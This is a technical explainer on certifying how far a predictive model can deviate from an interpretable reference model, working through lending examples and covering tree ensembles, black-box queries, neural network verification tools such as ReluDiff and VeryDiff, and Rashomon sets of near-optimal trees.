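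The bound can be too high but never too low, because treating the copies as separate still includes every case in which the copies agree. If the bound is within the lender's tolerance, the true deviation is too. If the bound is above the tolerance, the true deviation might also be above it, or the method might have overestimated.

The answer becomes exact again if the program groups all terms that share features and searches each group as a whole. In the example, it would treat the two terms as one group, try "no" and "yes", and find that the total is always 1. This is practical only if the groups are small. With 32 steps per feature, a group of four features has about a million combinations and a group of six has about a billion.

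Refaeli and colleagues saw this limit with models of bicycle rentals. Their method solved every case when the largest group had four or five features, but had much more difficulty with six. Across nine datasets, though, models with small separate groups were at most about one percentage point less accurate than models that allowed every pair of features to interact, and on some datasets they were more accurate.

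### Certification sets that are not boxes

Choosing each feature separately also assumes that C contains every combination of the allowed values. Suppose the lender accepts applications only from people whose income, in thousands, is at least their debt ratio. C is then the part of the rectangle where i ≥ d, which excludes the earlier answer, d = 40 and i = 0. Against the one-question tree, the maximum difference is now 0.44, at d = 40 and i = 40, where f gives 0.36 and the reference gives 0.8.

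Wei and colleagues suggest maximising over the smallest box that contains C. Here that box is the whole original rectangle, so the method returns 0.6, a valid but loose upper bound. The lender can tighten it by cutting C into strips that each cover ten points of debt ratio and boxing each strip separately. The strip from 30 to 40 then contains only incomes of 30 or more, and the bound falls to 0.48. A linear model such as f doesn't need the boxes. Because C has straight edges, standard linear programming finds the exact maximum of 0.44.

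If C consists of many boxes, such as a square around each known applicant, the program can solve the problem for each box and keep the largest result. In their mortgage experiments, Wei and colleagues did this for logistic regression and additive models with an eight-leaf reference tree. They ran it on a single 2.0 GHz processor core and used a small fraction of the server's 64 GB of memory. Running time rose with box size because larger boxes overlapped more of the reference tree's leaves, and it jumped when the boxes became large enough for categorical features to change value. Giving each feature's function more steps made little difference, probably because the program processed all the steps at once.

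### Readable structure and computable structure

Wei and colleagues argue that interpretability makes this kind of safety assessment easier. The calculations rely more narrowly on the models having few pieces and features that act separately. Small trees and simple additive models have these properties and are also easy to read, but a model can be easy to read without having these properties, and vice versa.

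A decision tree with a million leaves is too large for anyone to read, but a small reference can still keep the calculation short. Comparing two such trees could take up to a trillion comparisons, or about 12 days at a million per second. Comparing one of them with an eight-leaf reference would take at most eight million, or eight seconds.

In a more general analysis, Wei and colleagues assume that an interpretable function divides easily into a few regions and changes smoothly within each. These properties also make its maximum easier to find, so part of the link between interpretability and ease of computation comes from how they define interpretability. Different readable models also suit different questions. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) found that decision trees are easier to analyse than linear models for some questions and harder for others.

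Additive models can also be readable but hard to compute with. A neural additive model uses a small neural network for each feature, and people read it by plotting each network's output. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) showed that the difficulty lies in finding the highest and lowest points of each curve. This is easy if the curves are splines, which are made of simple polynomial pieces, or if each feature has only a few possible values, but it is hard in the worst case if the curves come from neural networks and the features are continuous. The paper also classes curves made from boosted trees as hard, whereas Wei and colleagues treat them as easy. Wei and colleagues seem to be right about ordinary trees, since a boosted model of one feature can change its output only at its split points, and a program can list all of those points.

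Plotting a curve can't replace the calculation, because the plotted points may miss a narrow dip. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the missed dip is deep enough to reverse the model's decision. They find the lowest value with a verifier, a program that can prove that a network's output never falls below a given value. They start with a range that must contain the lowest value, use the verifier to check whether the curve ever falls below the midpoint, and keep the half that contains the lowest value. Ten rounds narrow the range by a factor of about a thousand. They developed this method to explain individual predictions, but it could also find the highest and lowest values of each curve within a reference leaf, to any precision the lender wants.

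Even two linear models can be hard to compare if the lender looks at decisions instead of scores. For example, an application form might have 100 yes-or-no questions, each worth a fixed whole number of points. One model approves applicants with at least T points, and the other requires T + 1, so they disagree only about applicants with exactly T points. To find out whether such an applicant could exist, a program has to determine whether some of the questions' point values add up to exactly T. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, used it to prove that explaining the combined vote of two linear classifiers is intractable. Comparing scores avoids the problem. If each model's score is the number of points above its own threshold, the two scores differ by 1 for every applicant.

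A model can also be too large to read but easy to analyse. Checking whether small changes to an input can alter a tree ensemble's decision is NP-hard in general, but Calzavara and colleagues trained ensembles in which different trees split the same feature at well-separated values. If a feature can change by at most 2, and two trees split it at 12 and 17, no single change can cross both splits. A program can then check each tree separately and combine the results, which took seconds on ordinary hardware.

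## What remains computable for ensembles, neural networks and black boxes

The exact methods work when both models have a simple structure, but often only the reference does. A bank might want to compare an eight-leaf tree with a forest of several hundred trees, a neural network, or a vendor's model whose workings are secret. The simple reference still makes these comparisons easier, though how much easier depends on how much of the other model's structure an analyst can use.

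### Tree ensembles

A random forest scores an applicant by averaging one leaf value from each of its trees. Applicants who reach the same leaves therefore get the same score, and a program could in principle list every combination of leaves that an applicant could reach, as it does for two trees. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) recast this listing as a search through a graph. The graph has a node for each leaf and an edge between two leaves if one applicant could reach both.

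Wei and colleagues added the reference tree's leaves to the graph and looked for cliques, which are sets of nodes that are all joined to each other. A clique with one leaf from every tree marks a region where both the forest and the reference have a constant output. Checking the leaves in pairs is enough for numerical features, because if every two boxes in a group overlap, the whole group shares a common region.

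Suppose the lender's forest has two trees, and the reference is again the tree that splits at a debt ratio of 40. The forest's second tree gives low scores to people with hardly any debt, perhaps because they have little credit history.

| Tree | Leaf | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | R1: d ≤ 40 | 0.8 |
| Reference | R2: d > 40 | 0.2 |
| First tree | A1: d ≤ 30 | 0.9 |
| First tree | A2: d > 30 | 0.3 |
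| Second tree | B1: d ≤ 10 | 0.2 |
| Second tree | B2: d > 10, i ≤ 50 | 0.5 |
| Second tree | B3: d > 10, i > 50 | 0.8 |

There are 12 ways to pick one leaf from each tree, and in seven of them the leaves overlap. To avoid examining all seven, the program keeps a lower bound, which is the largest deviation found so far in a complete set of leaves, and an upper bound, which no remaining set can exceed. To calculate the upper bound, the program takes the leaves chosen so far and adds the most extreme compatible leaf from each remaining tree, without checking whether the added leaves overlap each other. This shortcut comes from *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020).

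The search then runs as follows:

1. The program starts with the reference. Under R1, the lowest compatible leaves are A2 and B1, which average 0.25, or 0.55 below the reference. Under R2, the largest possible deviation is 0.35, from A2 and B3. The upper bound is therefore 0.55.
2. R1 looks more promising, so the program tries adding each leaf of the first tree. Adding A2 rules out B1, because nobody has a debt ratio that is both above 30 and at most 10. The lowest remaining average is 0.4, so the bound for this branch drops to 0.4. The branch with A1 has a bound of only 0.25.
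3. Adding B2 to R1 and A2 completes a set. The forest gives 0.4 and the reference 0.8, so the lower bound is now 0.4.
4. No other branch can exceed 0.4, so the search stops.

The maximum deviation is 0.4, for applicants with an income of at most 50 and a debt ratio above 30 and at most 40. The program evaluated only one of the seven sets in full. If it had run out of time after the first step, the lender would have known only that the maximum deviation was between 0 and 0.55.

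A small reference helps because it adds only one tree to the graph. Choosing one of its leaves fixes the score to compare against and rules out every forest leaf that doesn't overlap with it. But a small reference doesn't simplify the forest itself. For K trees with n leaves each and d features, the worst-case time grows with n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, n^K is about 10⁹⁰, while (2Kn)^d is about 2.6 million for two features and about 10³² for ten.

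Wei and colleagues therefore gave each search two hours and kept the best bounds it had found. When they compared random forests with an eight-leaf tree on the income data, the upper bound on the maximum deviation fell as they added trees to the forest. They suggest that averaging over more trees may make the model smoother. The upper bound is valid whenever the search stops, so the lower values are guarantees. But we can conclude that the true maximum fell only if the smaller forests had deviations above the larger forests' upper bounds.

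Complete sets also became harder to find as the forests grew. The lender needs a complete set to have an actual applicant to examine. Without one, an upper bound of 0.5 rules out anything worse than 0.5 but gives an expert no case to judge.

### Models that can only be queried

If a vendor's model is a black box, a bank can only search for large deviations by trying one applicant after another. Wei and colleagues judge such a search by its simple regret, which is the true maximum deviation minus the largest deviation found after q queries. If the true maximum is 0.6 and the largest found is 0.45, the regret is 0.15. The bank can't calculate the regret because it doesn't know the true maximum, but theory can bound it if the models' outputs change smoothly with their inputs.

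A function h is smooth of order β if, for some constant c and any two inputs x and y,

|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ c × (distance between x and y)^β.

With β = 1, the output changes by at most c for each unit of distance. Wei and colleagues assume that an interpretable function is smooth in this sense within each of a few parts. A decision tree qualifies because its output is constant within a leaf, so c = 0. A linear model needs only one part, and c is its slope. If both models are interpretable, the difference between them is smooth wherever a part of one overlaps a part of the other.

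They then applied known results for a search method that keeps dividing the input space and spends more queries where the maximum might be. Leaving out constant factors, the regret is at most:

| Assessed model and reference | Bound on regret after q queries |
|---|---|
| Two black boxes | (ln q / q)^(1/(v + 2)) |
| Two interpretable models | (P / q)^(β/(d + 2β)) |
| One black box and one interpretable model | (ln q / q)^(1/(v + 2)) |

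Here P is the number of overlapping parts and d is the number of features. The number v describes how much of the input space has deviations close to the maximum. More exactly, it measures how quickly the number of small balls that fit into that region grows as the balls shrink. The maximum is easier to find when v is low.

The black-box exponent equals the exponent for two interpretable models when v = d/β. Interpretability therefore improves the bound only if v would otherwise exceed d/β, which can happen when a black box is rough. If the black box is smooth, an ordinary search may do just as well, but the bank cannot know this in advance.

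The third row is the usual situation in deployment, where a bank compares an opaque model with a reference it can read. In this analysis, the readable reference brings no improvement, because subtracting a smooth function from a rough one leaves a rough one. If the vendor's model has a sudden spike at a debt ratio of 23.7, the difference between the two models has the same spike, however simple the reference is.

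Comparing two models by queries alone takes many queries, even when both models are interpretable. With ten features and β = 1, the exponent is 1/12, so halving the bound takes 2¹² = 4,096 times as many queries. If 1,000 queries gave a bound of 0.4, the bank would need about 4 million for 0.2 and about 17 billion for 0.1. The factor is 16 with two features and about 4.2 million with 20. A program that can read the structure of trees or additive models doesn't need these queries, because it can calculate the answer directly.

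The formulas also leave out constants that nobody knows for a real black box. In practice, querying the model gives only a lower bound on the maximum deviation. Even if a million queries turn up no deviation above 0.3, the deviation could still be 0.9 for an applicant the bank never tried.

Wei and colleagues left open whether further assumptions about the black box would help. Monotonicity would help a great deal. Suppose the vendor can guarantee that the score never rises with debt and never falls with income. Within a leaf of the reference tree, the applicant with the lowest debt and highest income must then have the highest score, and the applicant with the highest debt and lowest income must have the lowest. Two queries per leaf give the exact answer, so a reference tree with eight leaves needs only 16 queries. This holds for any number of features, as long as the score moves in a known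 direction with each of them. The guarantee has to come from how the vendor built the model, because the bank cannot establish monotonicity by queries either.

### Neural networks against a constant or a tree

The maximum may be hard to compute for a neural network even when the analyst has full access to it. A network passes its input through layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants and usually applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU either sets a unit to zero or leaves it unchanged, so a network with 250 units has up to 2²⁵⁰ combinations of zero and non-zero units.

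If the reference is a constant, the maximum deviation depends only on the network's highest and lowest outputs. Finding or bounding these is ordinary verification of a single network, which has a large literature and a yearly competition, most recently *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Wei and colleagues point out that such methods in effect already compare a network with a constant.

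They left comparisons between a network and a more detailed reference to future work, but using a tree as the reference requires little new method. As with additive models, the analyst needs only the highest and lowest output in each leaf, and a leaf is a box, which is a standard input region for a verifier. An eight-leaf tree therefore gives 16 single-network problems, though each is now hard to solve. If the verifier can only bound an output within a range, the lender gets an upper bound on the deviation instead of an exact value.

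The size of the boxes may be the main obstacle. Researchers have mostly evaluated verifiers on small neighbourhoods around known inputs, typically changing each feature by no more than 0.1 on a normalised scale, but one leaf of a reference tree may cover half of all possible applicants. Splitting the leaf into smaller boxes tightens the bounds, but each box is a separate problem to solve, and the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of features.

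### Verifying two networks together

Sometimes the reference is itself a network, for example when developers shrink a trusted network so that it runs faster. Subtracting one network's output range from the other's can greatly overstate how much they differ, because it ignores that both receive the same input. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with two models, 2.1x and 2x, where x lies between −1 and 1. Their outputs range from −2.1 to 2.1 and from −2 to 2, so subtracting the ranges allows a difference of up to 4.1. The true difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1.

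Joining the networks into one large network that outputs their difference does not solve the problem either. Paulsen and colleagues did this with two identical networks and used existing tools to try to prove that the difference was always close to zero. One tool could not prove it however long it ran, and another ran for several hours without finishing. Their own tool, ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second.

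ReluDiff follows both networks at once and limits the difference between matching units, layer by layer. If W and W′ are the weights of a layer in the two networks, b and b′ the added constants, x the first network's input to the layer, and δ the difference that has built up so far, then

new δ = (W − W′)x + W′δ + (b − b′).

The first term is the difference that the layer's own weights introduce, and the second is the earlier difference carried forward. If the weights are similar, both stay small. ReLU never makes a difference larger, but it may shrink or remove it, depending on whether each unit is positive. When the tool can't determine whether a unit is positive, it has to allow for every possibility.

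We can extend the one-line models by applying ReLU to 2.1x and 2x, then multiplying the first result by 3 and the second by 3.1. The difference after the first layer lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and ReLU keeps it within that range. The first network's value after ReLU lies between 0 and 2.1. The difference after the second layer is the sum of two terms. The first is (3 − 3.1) times the first network's value, which lies between −0.21 and 0, and the second is 3.1 times the earlier difference, which lies between −0.31 and 0.31. The sum lies between −0.52 and 0.31, so the deviation is at most 0.52. Subtracting the two output ranges would have given 6.3. The true maximum is 0.1, so even the better method overestimates it fivefold after two layers, and the error tends to grow with depth. To reduce the error, the tool splits the input region into smaller ones and repeats the calculation on each.

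ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 test properties, while no other tool in the comparison proved more than 413. *NeuroDiff* (2020) tightened the approximations. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presented VeryDiff, a tool that describes possible values with zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre point plus a list of sources of variation. Both networks can share the same sources, so variation that affects them equally cancels. In a worked example in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), the computed difference between two copies of a network is exactly zero.

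Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on an ordinary four-core computer, with a limit of two minutes per problem in most of their tests. One set of 306 problems involved networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs and five layers of 50 units. VeryDiff checked whether a network's outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original's after pruning (removing some units). It proved that they did in 150 cases, found a counterexample in 153, and left three undecided.

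The program was less successful on 701 problems about a digit-recognition network with 784 inputs and two layers of 100 units. These problems covered only small changes to known images. It proved 352 and found counterexamples to 62, leaving about two in five unresolved. Without tracking differences layer by layer, it proved only 23. The largest networks it was tested on had three layers of 1,024 units.

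Proofs over larger regions are harder, partly because the networks actually differ. Teuber and colleagues pruned and retrained small networks that classify particle collisions, then asked whether each new network always chose the same class as the original when the original was confident. They found counterexamples for 1,427 of 1,600 problems, although 17 of the 40 pruned networks had lost much of their accuracy. One successful proof, for a network with two layers of 20 units and a confidence threshold of 90%, took 300 seconds of the ten minutes that the researchers allowed for each of these problems.

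The approach works best when the networks are nearly the same, and its advantage shrank as their weights moved apart and as the networks got deeper. It did not help prove that two networks always choose the same class, regardless of confidence. Deciding whether the outputs of two ReLU networks stay within a given distance of each other is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Work from 2026 has widened the uses of this method more than its reach:

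- *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to compare a network with a version that uses polynomials for encrypted computation. It still relies on matching architectures and similar weights.
- Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, split problems according to the differences between matching units. They tested this on 817 problems and solved more than earlier methods did, but they compared one network's outputs for two similar inputs, not two different networks.
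- Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, handle pruned networks by putting zeros where the missing units were. They also replace the worst case with a weaker guarantee, that the networks stay close on at least a given share of the inputs.

Li and colleagues argue that a pass-or-fail test treats a network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs the same as one that deviates on 10%. This is a fair objection when a developer is choosing between compressed networks. But a safety check loses a lot if it replaces the pass-or-fail test with a deviation rate, because the dangerous input may be among the 0.5%.

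Much larger models can be checked if the question is narrow enough. The tool in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) took from 11 seconds for a language model with 70 million parameters to 350 seconds for one with 12 billion. But it proves only that two pieces of software implement the same model, so it can't compare two models with different training.

A lender who wants a proof therefore has a reason to choose a reference network that closely resembles the one being checked. This conflicts with the advice to build references from different data or methods, which is meant to avoid close copies because they probably share many of the original's faults.

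### Replacing the network with a surrogate

Another idea is to fit a simple surrogate model, s, to the network and compare the surrogate with the reference. The surrogate here stands in for the assessed model f, so this avoids the circularity of using it as the reference. If D obeys the triangle inequality, then

maximum of D(f, f0) ≤ maximum of D(f, s) + maximum of D(s, f0).

The absolute difference satisfies the triangle inequality, since the distance between two scores is never more than the sum of their distances from a third. The squared difference doesn't, because the squared difference between 0 and 0.2 is 0.04, while those between 0 and 0.1 and between 0.1 and 0.2 add up to only 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

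If the surrogate and the reference are both small trees, the last term is easy to compute exactly. Suppose it is 0.2 and the surrogate is always within 0.05 of the network. Then the network deviates from the reference by at most 0.25, and finding this bound doesn't require analysing the two together.

The difficulty is that the 0.05 has to hold for every input in the certification set, and Wei and colleagues knew of no explanation method that guarantees this. Researchers usually report a surrogate's fidelity as an average. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019), for example, trees agreed with deep models on 89% of examples on average. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) offers a guarantee, but only about the probability that the two models agree on an input. Where they disagree, their scores could differ by as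 much as 1. The bound on the deviation would then be 1.2, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024) describes a search for regions in which an explanation stays faithful to a black box. The guarantees are probabilistic and apply only within each region. Wei and colleagues suggest fitting the surrogate by quantile regression, which would target its large errors instead of its average error, but they don't know whether this would give even an approximate guarantee.

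If a network's weights are available, a verifier could check the network directly against the reference tree. It could also supply the missing bound by checking the network against the surrogate in each of the surrogate's leaves, but this would give a looser answer. If the surrogate needs 50 leaves to imitate the network well and the reference has eight, going through the surrogate means solving 100 verification problems instead of 16.

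A surrogate is more useful for finding suspicious inputs. The lender can compute where the surrogate and the reference differ most, then run the real model on those applicants. Any large deviation found this way is real, even if the surrogate is poor elsewhere. A surrogate can also help when the lender wants to try many references on the same network. The bound between the network and its surrogate is slow to compute, but it doesn't involve the reference, so the lender computes it only once. Each new reference tree then needs only a quick comparison with the surrogate tree.

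## How the choice of reference changes which inputs look most deviant

The lending model f = 0.6 − 0.01d + 0.004i deviates by at most 0.6 from both the constant reference of 0.6 and the debt tree, which gives 0.2 to applicants with a debt ratio above 40 and 0.8 to everyone else. However, the applicants with the largest deviation differ between the two references. They change again when f is compared with an income tree, which gives 0.3 to applicants with an income below 30 and 0.7 to everyone else, or with an additive reference, 0.75 − 0.01d + 0.002i, which has the same debt term as f but half the weight on income.

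The table shows how far f deviates from each reference for three applicants. The highest figure in each column is also the maximum over all possible applicants.

| Applicant | f | Constant 0.6 | Debt tree | Income tree | Additive reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 60, i = 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| d = 40, i = 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| d = 60, i = 30 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.09 |

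A reviewer using the income tree would start with the third applicant, but one using the debt tree would probably never look at that applicant, because the deviation from the debt tree is only 0.08.

### Why each kind of reference picks out different inputs

Subtracting a constant shifts every score by the same amount, so the largest deviation must be at f's highest or lowest score, and the constant only decides which. The strongest applicant, with no debt and an income of 100, scores 1, and the weakest, with a debt ratio of 60 and no income, scores 0. Against a constant c, their deviations are 1 − c and c. The most deviant applicant is the strongest when c = 0.49 and the weakest when c = 0.51, with a deviation of 0.51 in both cases. Changing the reference by 0.02 therefore sends the reviewer to the opposite corner of the input space.

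A tree's output is constant within a leaf while f keeps changing, so the gap between them is widest at a corner of some leaf. At that corner, features that the tree ignores are at the extremes of the certification set, and features that it splits on can be at the cut-off. The debt tree ignores income, so its most deviant applicant has no income and a debt ratio of exactly 40, which is the tree's cut-off. The income tree ignores debt, so its most deviant applicant has the highest possible debt ratio and an income of exactly 30, which is that tree's cut-off.

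Suppose the debt tree splits at a debt ratio of T instead of 40. The largest deviation on one side of the split is 0.2 + 0.01T, for an applicant at the cut-off with no income. On the other side it is just under 0.8 − 0.01T, for an applicant just past the cut-off with an income of 100. The two are equal at T = 30. Splitting at 40 and splitting at 20 both give a maximum of about 0.6, but they would give a reviewer opposite worries. The reviewer would see a poor applicant to whom f gives 0.2 and the tree 0.8 if the split is at 40, and a rich applicant to whom f gives 0.8 and the tree 0.2 if it is at 20.

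Against the additive reference, whatever the two models share cancels out:

f − f0 = −0.15 + 0.002i.

The difference no longer depends on the debt ratio, so all applicants with no income tie for the maximum of 0.15. This is a quarter of the maximum with the debt tree, but f is no safer. If both models penalised debt far too lightly, the comparison would not show it for any applicant. Here too, a small change to the reference can move the maximum. If the reference started from 0.65 instead of 0.75, the difference would run from −0.05 to +0.15, and the most deviant applicants would be the richest instead of the poorest.

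### How much a small change in the reference can matter

Experts rarely stand behind a reference to the last decimal place, so it helps to know which results would survive a small revision. Suppose D is a metric, meaning that it is zero only for equal outputs, is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, as the absolute difference does. Suppose also that a second reference, g0, never differs from f0 by more than e on any input in C. Then for every input,

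D(f, f0) − e ≤ D(f, g0) ≤ D(f, f0) + e.

No deviation moves by more than e, so the maximum can't either.

The set of most deviant inputs is less stable. If M is the maximum deviation against f0, the input that reached it still has a deviation of at least M − e against g0. Another input's deviation can rise by up to e, so it can match or exceed the first input's if it started within 2e of M. The most deviant inputs are therefore sure to stay in a given region only if every input outside it has a deviation below M − 2e against f0.

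The constant references show that a smaller margin would not be enough. With c = 0.49, the strongest applicant has the largest deviation, and the weakest applicant's is 0.02 smaller. Raising c by 0.01 lowers the strongest applicant's deviation by 0.01 and raises the weakest applicant's by the same amount, so the two tie.

A set of inputs gives the lender something more reliable to examine than a single applicant. If the reference is the constant 0.6 and the experts would accept any reference within 0.05 of it, the inputs to examine are those with a deviation of at least 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. They form a small triangle with corners at (60, 0), (50, 0) and (60, 25), where the first number is the debt ratio and the second is the income. Whichever acceptable reference the lender uses, the most deviant applicant will be in that triangle.

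The number e is the maximum deviation between the two references, so a program can calculate it exactly for small trees. For the debt tree and the income tree, it is 0.5. Since 2e is then larger than any deviation in the example, the bound does not restrict the location.

The bound can also be much too pessimistic for trees. Moving the debt tree's cut-off from 40 to 41 changes its output by 0.6 for the applicants in between, so e is 0.6, but the maximum deviation rises only from 0.60 to 0.61. A better analysis would use the fact that the two trees agree everywhere else. A similar problem arises when D includes a penalty for crossing a decision threshold. D can still be a metric, but it treats two references on opposite sides of the threshold as far apart even if their scores almost match.

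For some references, the uncertainty differs from input to input. With CHADS2, the stroke rate per 100 patient-years is 5.9 at a score of 3 (95% interval 4.6 to 7.3) and 18.2 at a score of 6 (10.5 to 27.4). Suppose a hospital's model predicts a rate of 12 for a patient with a score of 3 and 26 for a patient with a score of 6. The second prediction looks more deviant, since it differs from the CHADS2 rate by 7.8 and the first differs by 6.1, but the intervals allow a difference of 4.7 to 7.4 for the first and 0 to 15.5 for the second. The hospital can't tell which prediction is further from the true rate, so it should look at both.

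### Case studies with one reference each

Wei and colleagues wrote that changing the reference will change the deviation values and, perhaps more importantly, which inputs deviate most. Their experiments did not measure this, because each of the three datasets had a single reference, a decision tree with eight leaves. They varied the assessed model and the size of the certification set but never the tree. The results are still useful for diagnosis, because each large deviation pointed to a particular kind of problem.

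In the mortgage data, the additive model's probability fell furthest below the reference's in the leaf where the tree always outputs 0.652, and the reference seemed too coarse there. When the certification set contained only real applications, the most deviant one had an income of $77,000, a debt ratio of 46% and a loan worth 95% of the property's value. As Wei and colleagues widened the set, the most deviant applicant's income fell to $28,500 or less, the property's value fell to $120,000, and the debt ratio rose to 52%, the edge of the leaf. The search ended in a corner of the leaf, as it does in the lending example, so a tree with other cut-offs would have produced a different applicant. The diagnosis that the reference is too coarse doesn't depend on the exact corner, though, because the tree gives the same output throughout the leaf.

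The largest deviation in the other direction was a conflict over policy. It always involved applicants with debt ratios above 52% who had requested a preapproval, whether the certification set held only real applications or the whole input space. Other details changed, such as the loan, which went from 74% of the property's value to less than a third of it because a smaller loan raises the additive model's score. An expert should rule on the details that stayed the same, which are the high debt ratio and the preapproval request.

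In the income data, an odd dip at capital losses of $1,598 to $1,759 suggested a fault in the assessed model. The dip was found in a leaf covering married, well-educated people with large capital gains, to whom the reference gave a probability of 0.996.

This artefact could have gone unnoticed with another reference. The dip lowers the additive model's score, so it produces a large deviation only where the reference gives a high one. If the reference had low outputs, the largest deviation would be at the model's highest scores, far from the dip. An additive reference with the same dip would also hide it, because the two dips would cancel. A different tree would probably still have exposed the dip if it gave high scores in some leaf and left capital losses unrestricted there, because in an additive model the dip makes its full contribution whatever the other features are.

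A logistic regression model deviated from the same tree for a reason that is not a fault in either model. The tree gave people with high capital gains a 0.965 probability of having a high income. Among these people, the regression model gave its lowest score to a 17-year-old with the least education who worked one hour a week. High capital gains suggest a high income, but this person's age, education and working hours suggest a low one. Wei and colleagues suggest that such a disagreement may be a reason to be cautious about both models, perhaps by combining them or abstaining.

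The most deviant inputs can also reveal a problem with the certification set. In the income data, some of them were impossible, such as a female husband, if husbands are male by definition. These combinations contributed little to the deviation, so excluding them would probably not have changed it much.

Impossible inputs may matter more in the third dataset, 2.26 million loans from the online lender Lending Club. The logistic regression model's most deviant loan was a five-year small-business loan to a borrower with an annual income of $100 and a debt ratio of 999%. Fixed formulas link income, instalments and debt ratio, and Wei and colleagues could not say whether these values were consistent. The most deviant loan among the real records already had an income of $1,700 and a debt ratio of 505%, so widening the set does not explain all of the strangeness. An analyst should check for a data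 error before attributing the deviation to either model.

The additive model deviated much less on these loans, probably because its curves level off while the regression model's straight lines don't. A deviation from the reference tree is still weak evidence, because the tree's accuracy of 79.8% was no better than predicting that every borrower would repay. The tree's splits did make sense, with better loan grades and lighter instalments leading to higher repayment probabilities.

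On the income data, trees with nine or ten leaves deviated from the eight-leaf reference tree by at most 0.114, whereas some logistic regression models deviated by more than 0.94. The researchers trained all the trees with the same software on the same data, so the slightly larger trees probably repeated most of the reference's splits. This suggests that a tree reference can make other trees look safer than regression models, just as the lending model looked safer against the additive reference than against the trees.

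### How much equally accurate models disagree

Many possible references often fit the same records about equally well. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set. The lender's choice among them would hardly matter if they all gave nearly the same outputs.

*Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers* (Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki, 2021) compared top classifiers whose performance differed by less than 5% and found that they disagreed on between 10.64% and 28.81% of validation cases, depending on the dataset. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that relying on any single medical model exposes some patients to predictions that depend only on the random seed used in training. The paper adds that disagreement can expose biases and errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

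More reassuring evidence comes from prisons in Catalonia, which have used the RisCanvi tool since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 point-score models of similar accuracy as possible replacements and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two of the models agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Most disagreements were about people close to the decision threshold.

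The models could have agreed much less often. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Singh and Castillo used this to calculate the lowest possible average agreement, which occurs when errors are spread as evenly as possible across people. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of the time, roughly the error rate of their basic models, the formula gives about 54%. Actual agreement was higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people. This makes the choice between them less arbitrary, but it also means that any one of them would be a poor reference for another.

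Two models can agree closely on real people and still differ widely on some inputs in the certification set. The 78 models assigned very different numbers of points to the same features, and an unusual combination of features can make those differences add up. Suppose the first model assigns two more points than the second for each of ten yes-or-no features, and two fewer for each of another ten. For most people, the differences largely cancel. But somebody with only the first ten features gets 20 more points from the first model.

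Two reference models can agree on all the available data and still differ on other cases. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that gave identical predictions for every case in a dataset, although gender influenced one and the other relied on factors such as income and tax history. If the certification set contained only those cases, and the lender compared only decisions, either model would give the same result as a reference. With a wider set, the results could differ for applicants whose combination of gender and finances was missing from the data.

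The percentages in these studies also count conflicting decisions, not differences in score, so the lender can't use them as e in the stability bound and has to compare the references directly to find it.

### Testing many near-optimal trees

A lender could measure the effect of the choice of reference by repeating the comparison with every tree that fits the data almost as well as the best one. In 2022 this was hard to do on large datasets, but finding the trees has since become much faster. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates how good each partial tree could become and drops the unpromising ones early. On a credit dataset with 30,000 records, it took 26 seconds, compared with 18 hours for an exact method. On the income data that Wei and colleagues used, it took about four and a half minutes instead of nearly 16 hours.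 The algorithm can miss trees, but wherever the full set was known, it found more than 98% of them on average.

These sets can contain more than a million trees. In the earlier example with 20 features, comparing each eight-leaf tree took 10,240 look-ups, so comparing a million such trees would take about ten billion, which an ordinary computer can probably do in minutes. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) represents the whole set in a form that supports certification without listing each tree.

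The result would be a distribution of answers instead of a single one. The lender might learn that the most deviant applicant has a debt ratio above 50 for 95% of the reference trees, or that the most deviant applicant falls in one group for half the trees and in an unrelated group for the other half. In the second case, reporting only one group would be misleading.

However, many of the trees would add nothing, because they are the same decision rule written in another way. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* found only about 2,135 distinct rules among about 12,785 near-optimal trees for a dataset on reoffending, and about 55 among 666 for a dataset on shopping coupons. A lender who counted every tree would give extra weight to rules that happen to have many equivalent forms.

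References that make the same decisions can still give different scores, so they can't always be removed as duplicates. Suppose two trees approve applicants only if they have both a job and savings. Everyone without a job shares a leaf and a score in the tree that splits on jobs first, while everyone without savings does in the tree that splits on savings first. Someone with a job but no savings may therefore get different scores from the two trees, so they count as different references for the maximum deviation.

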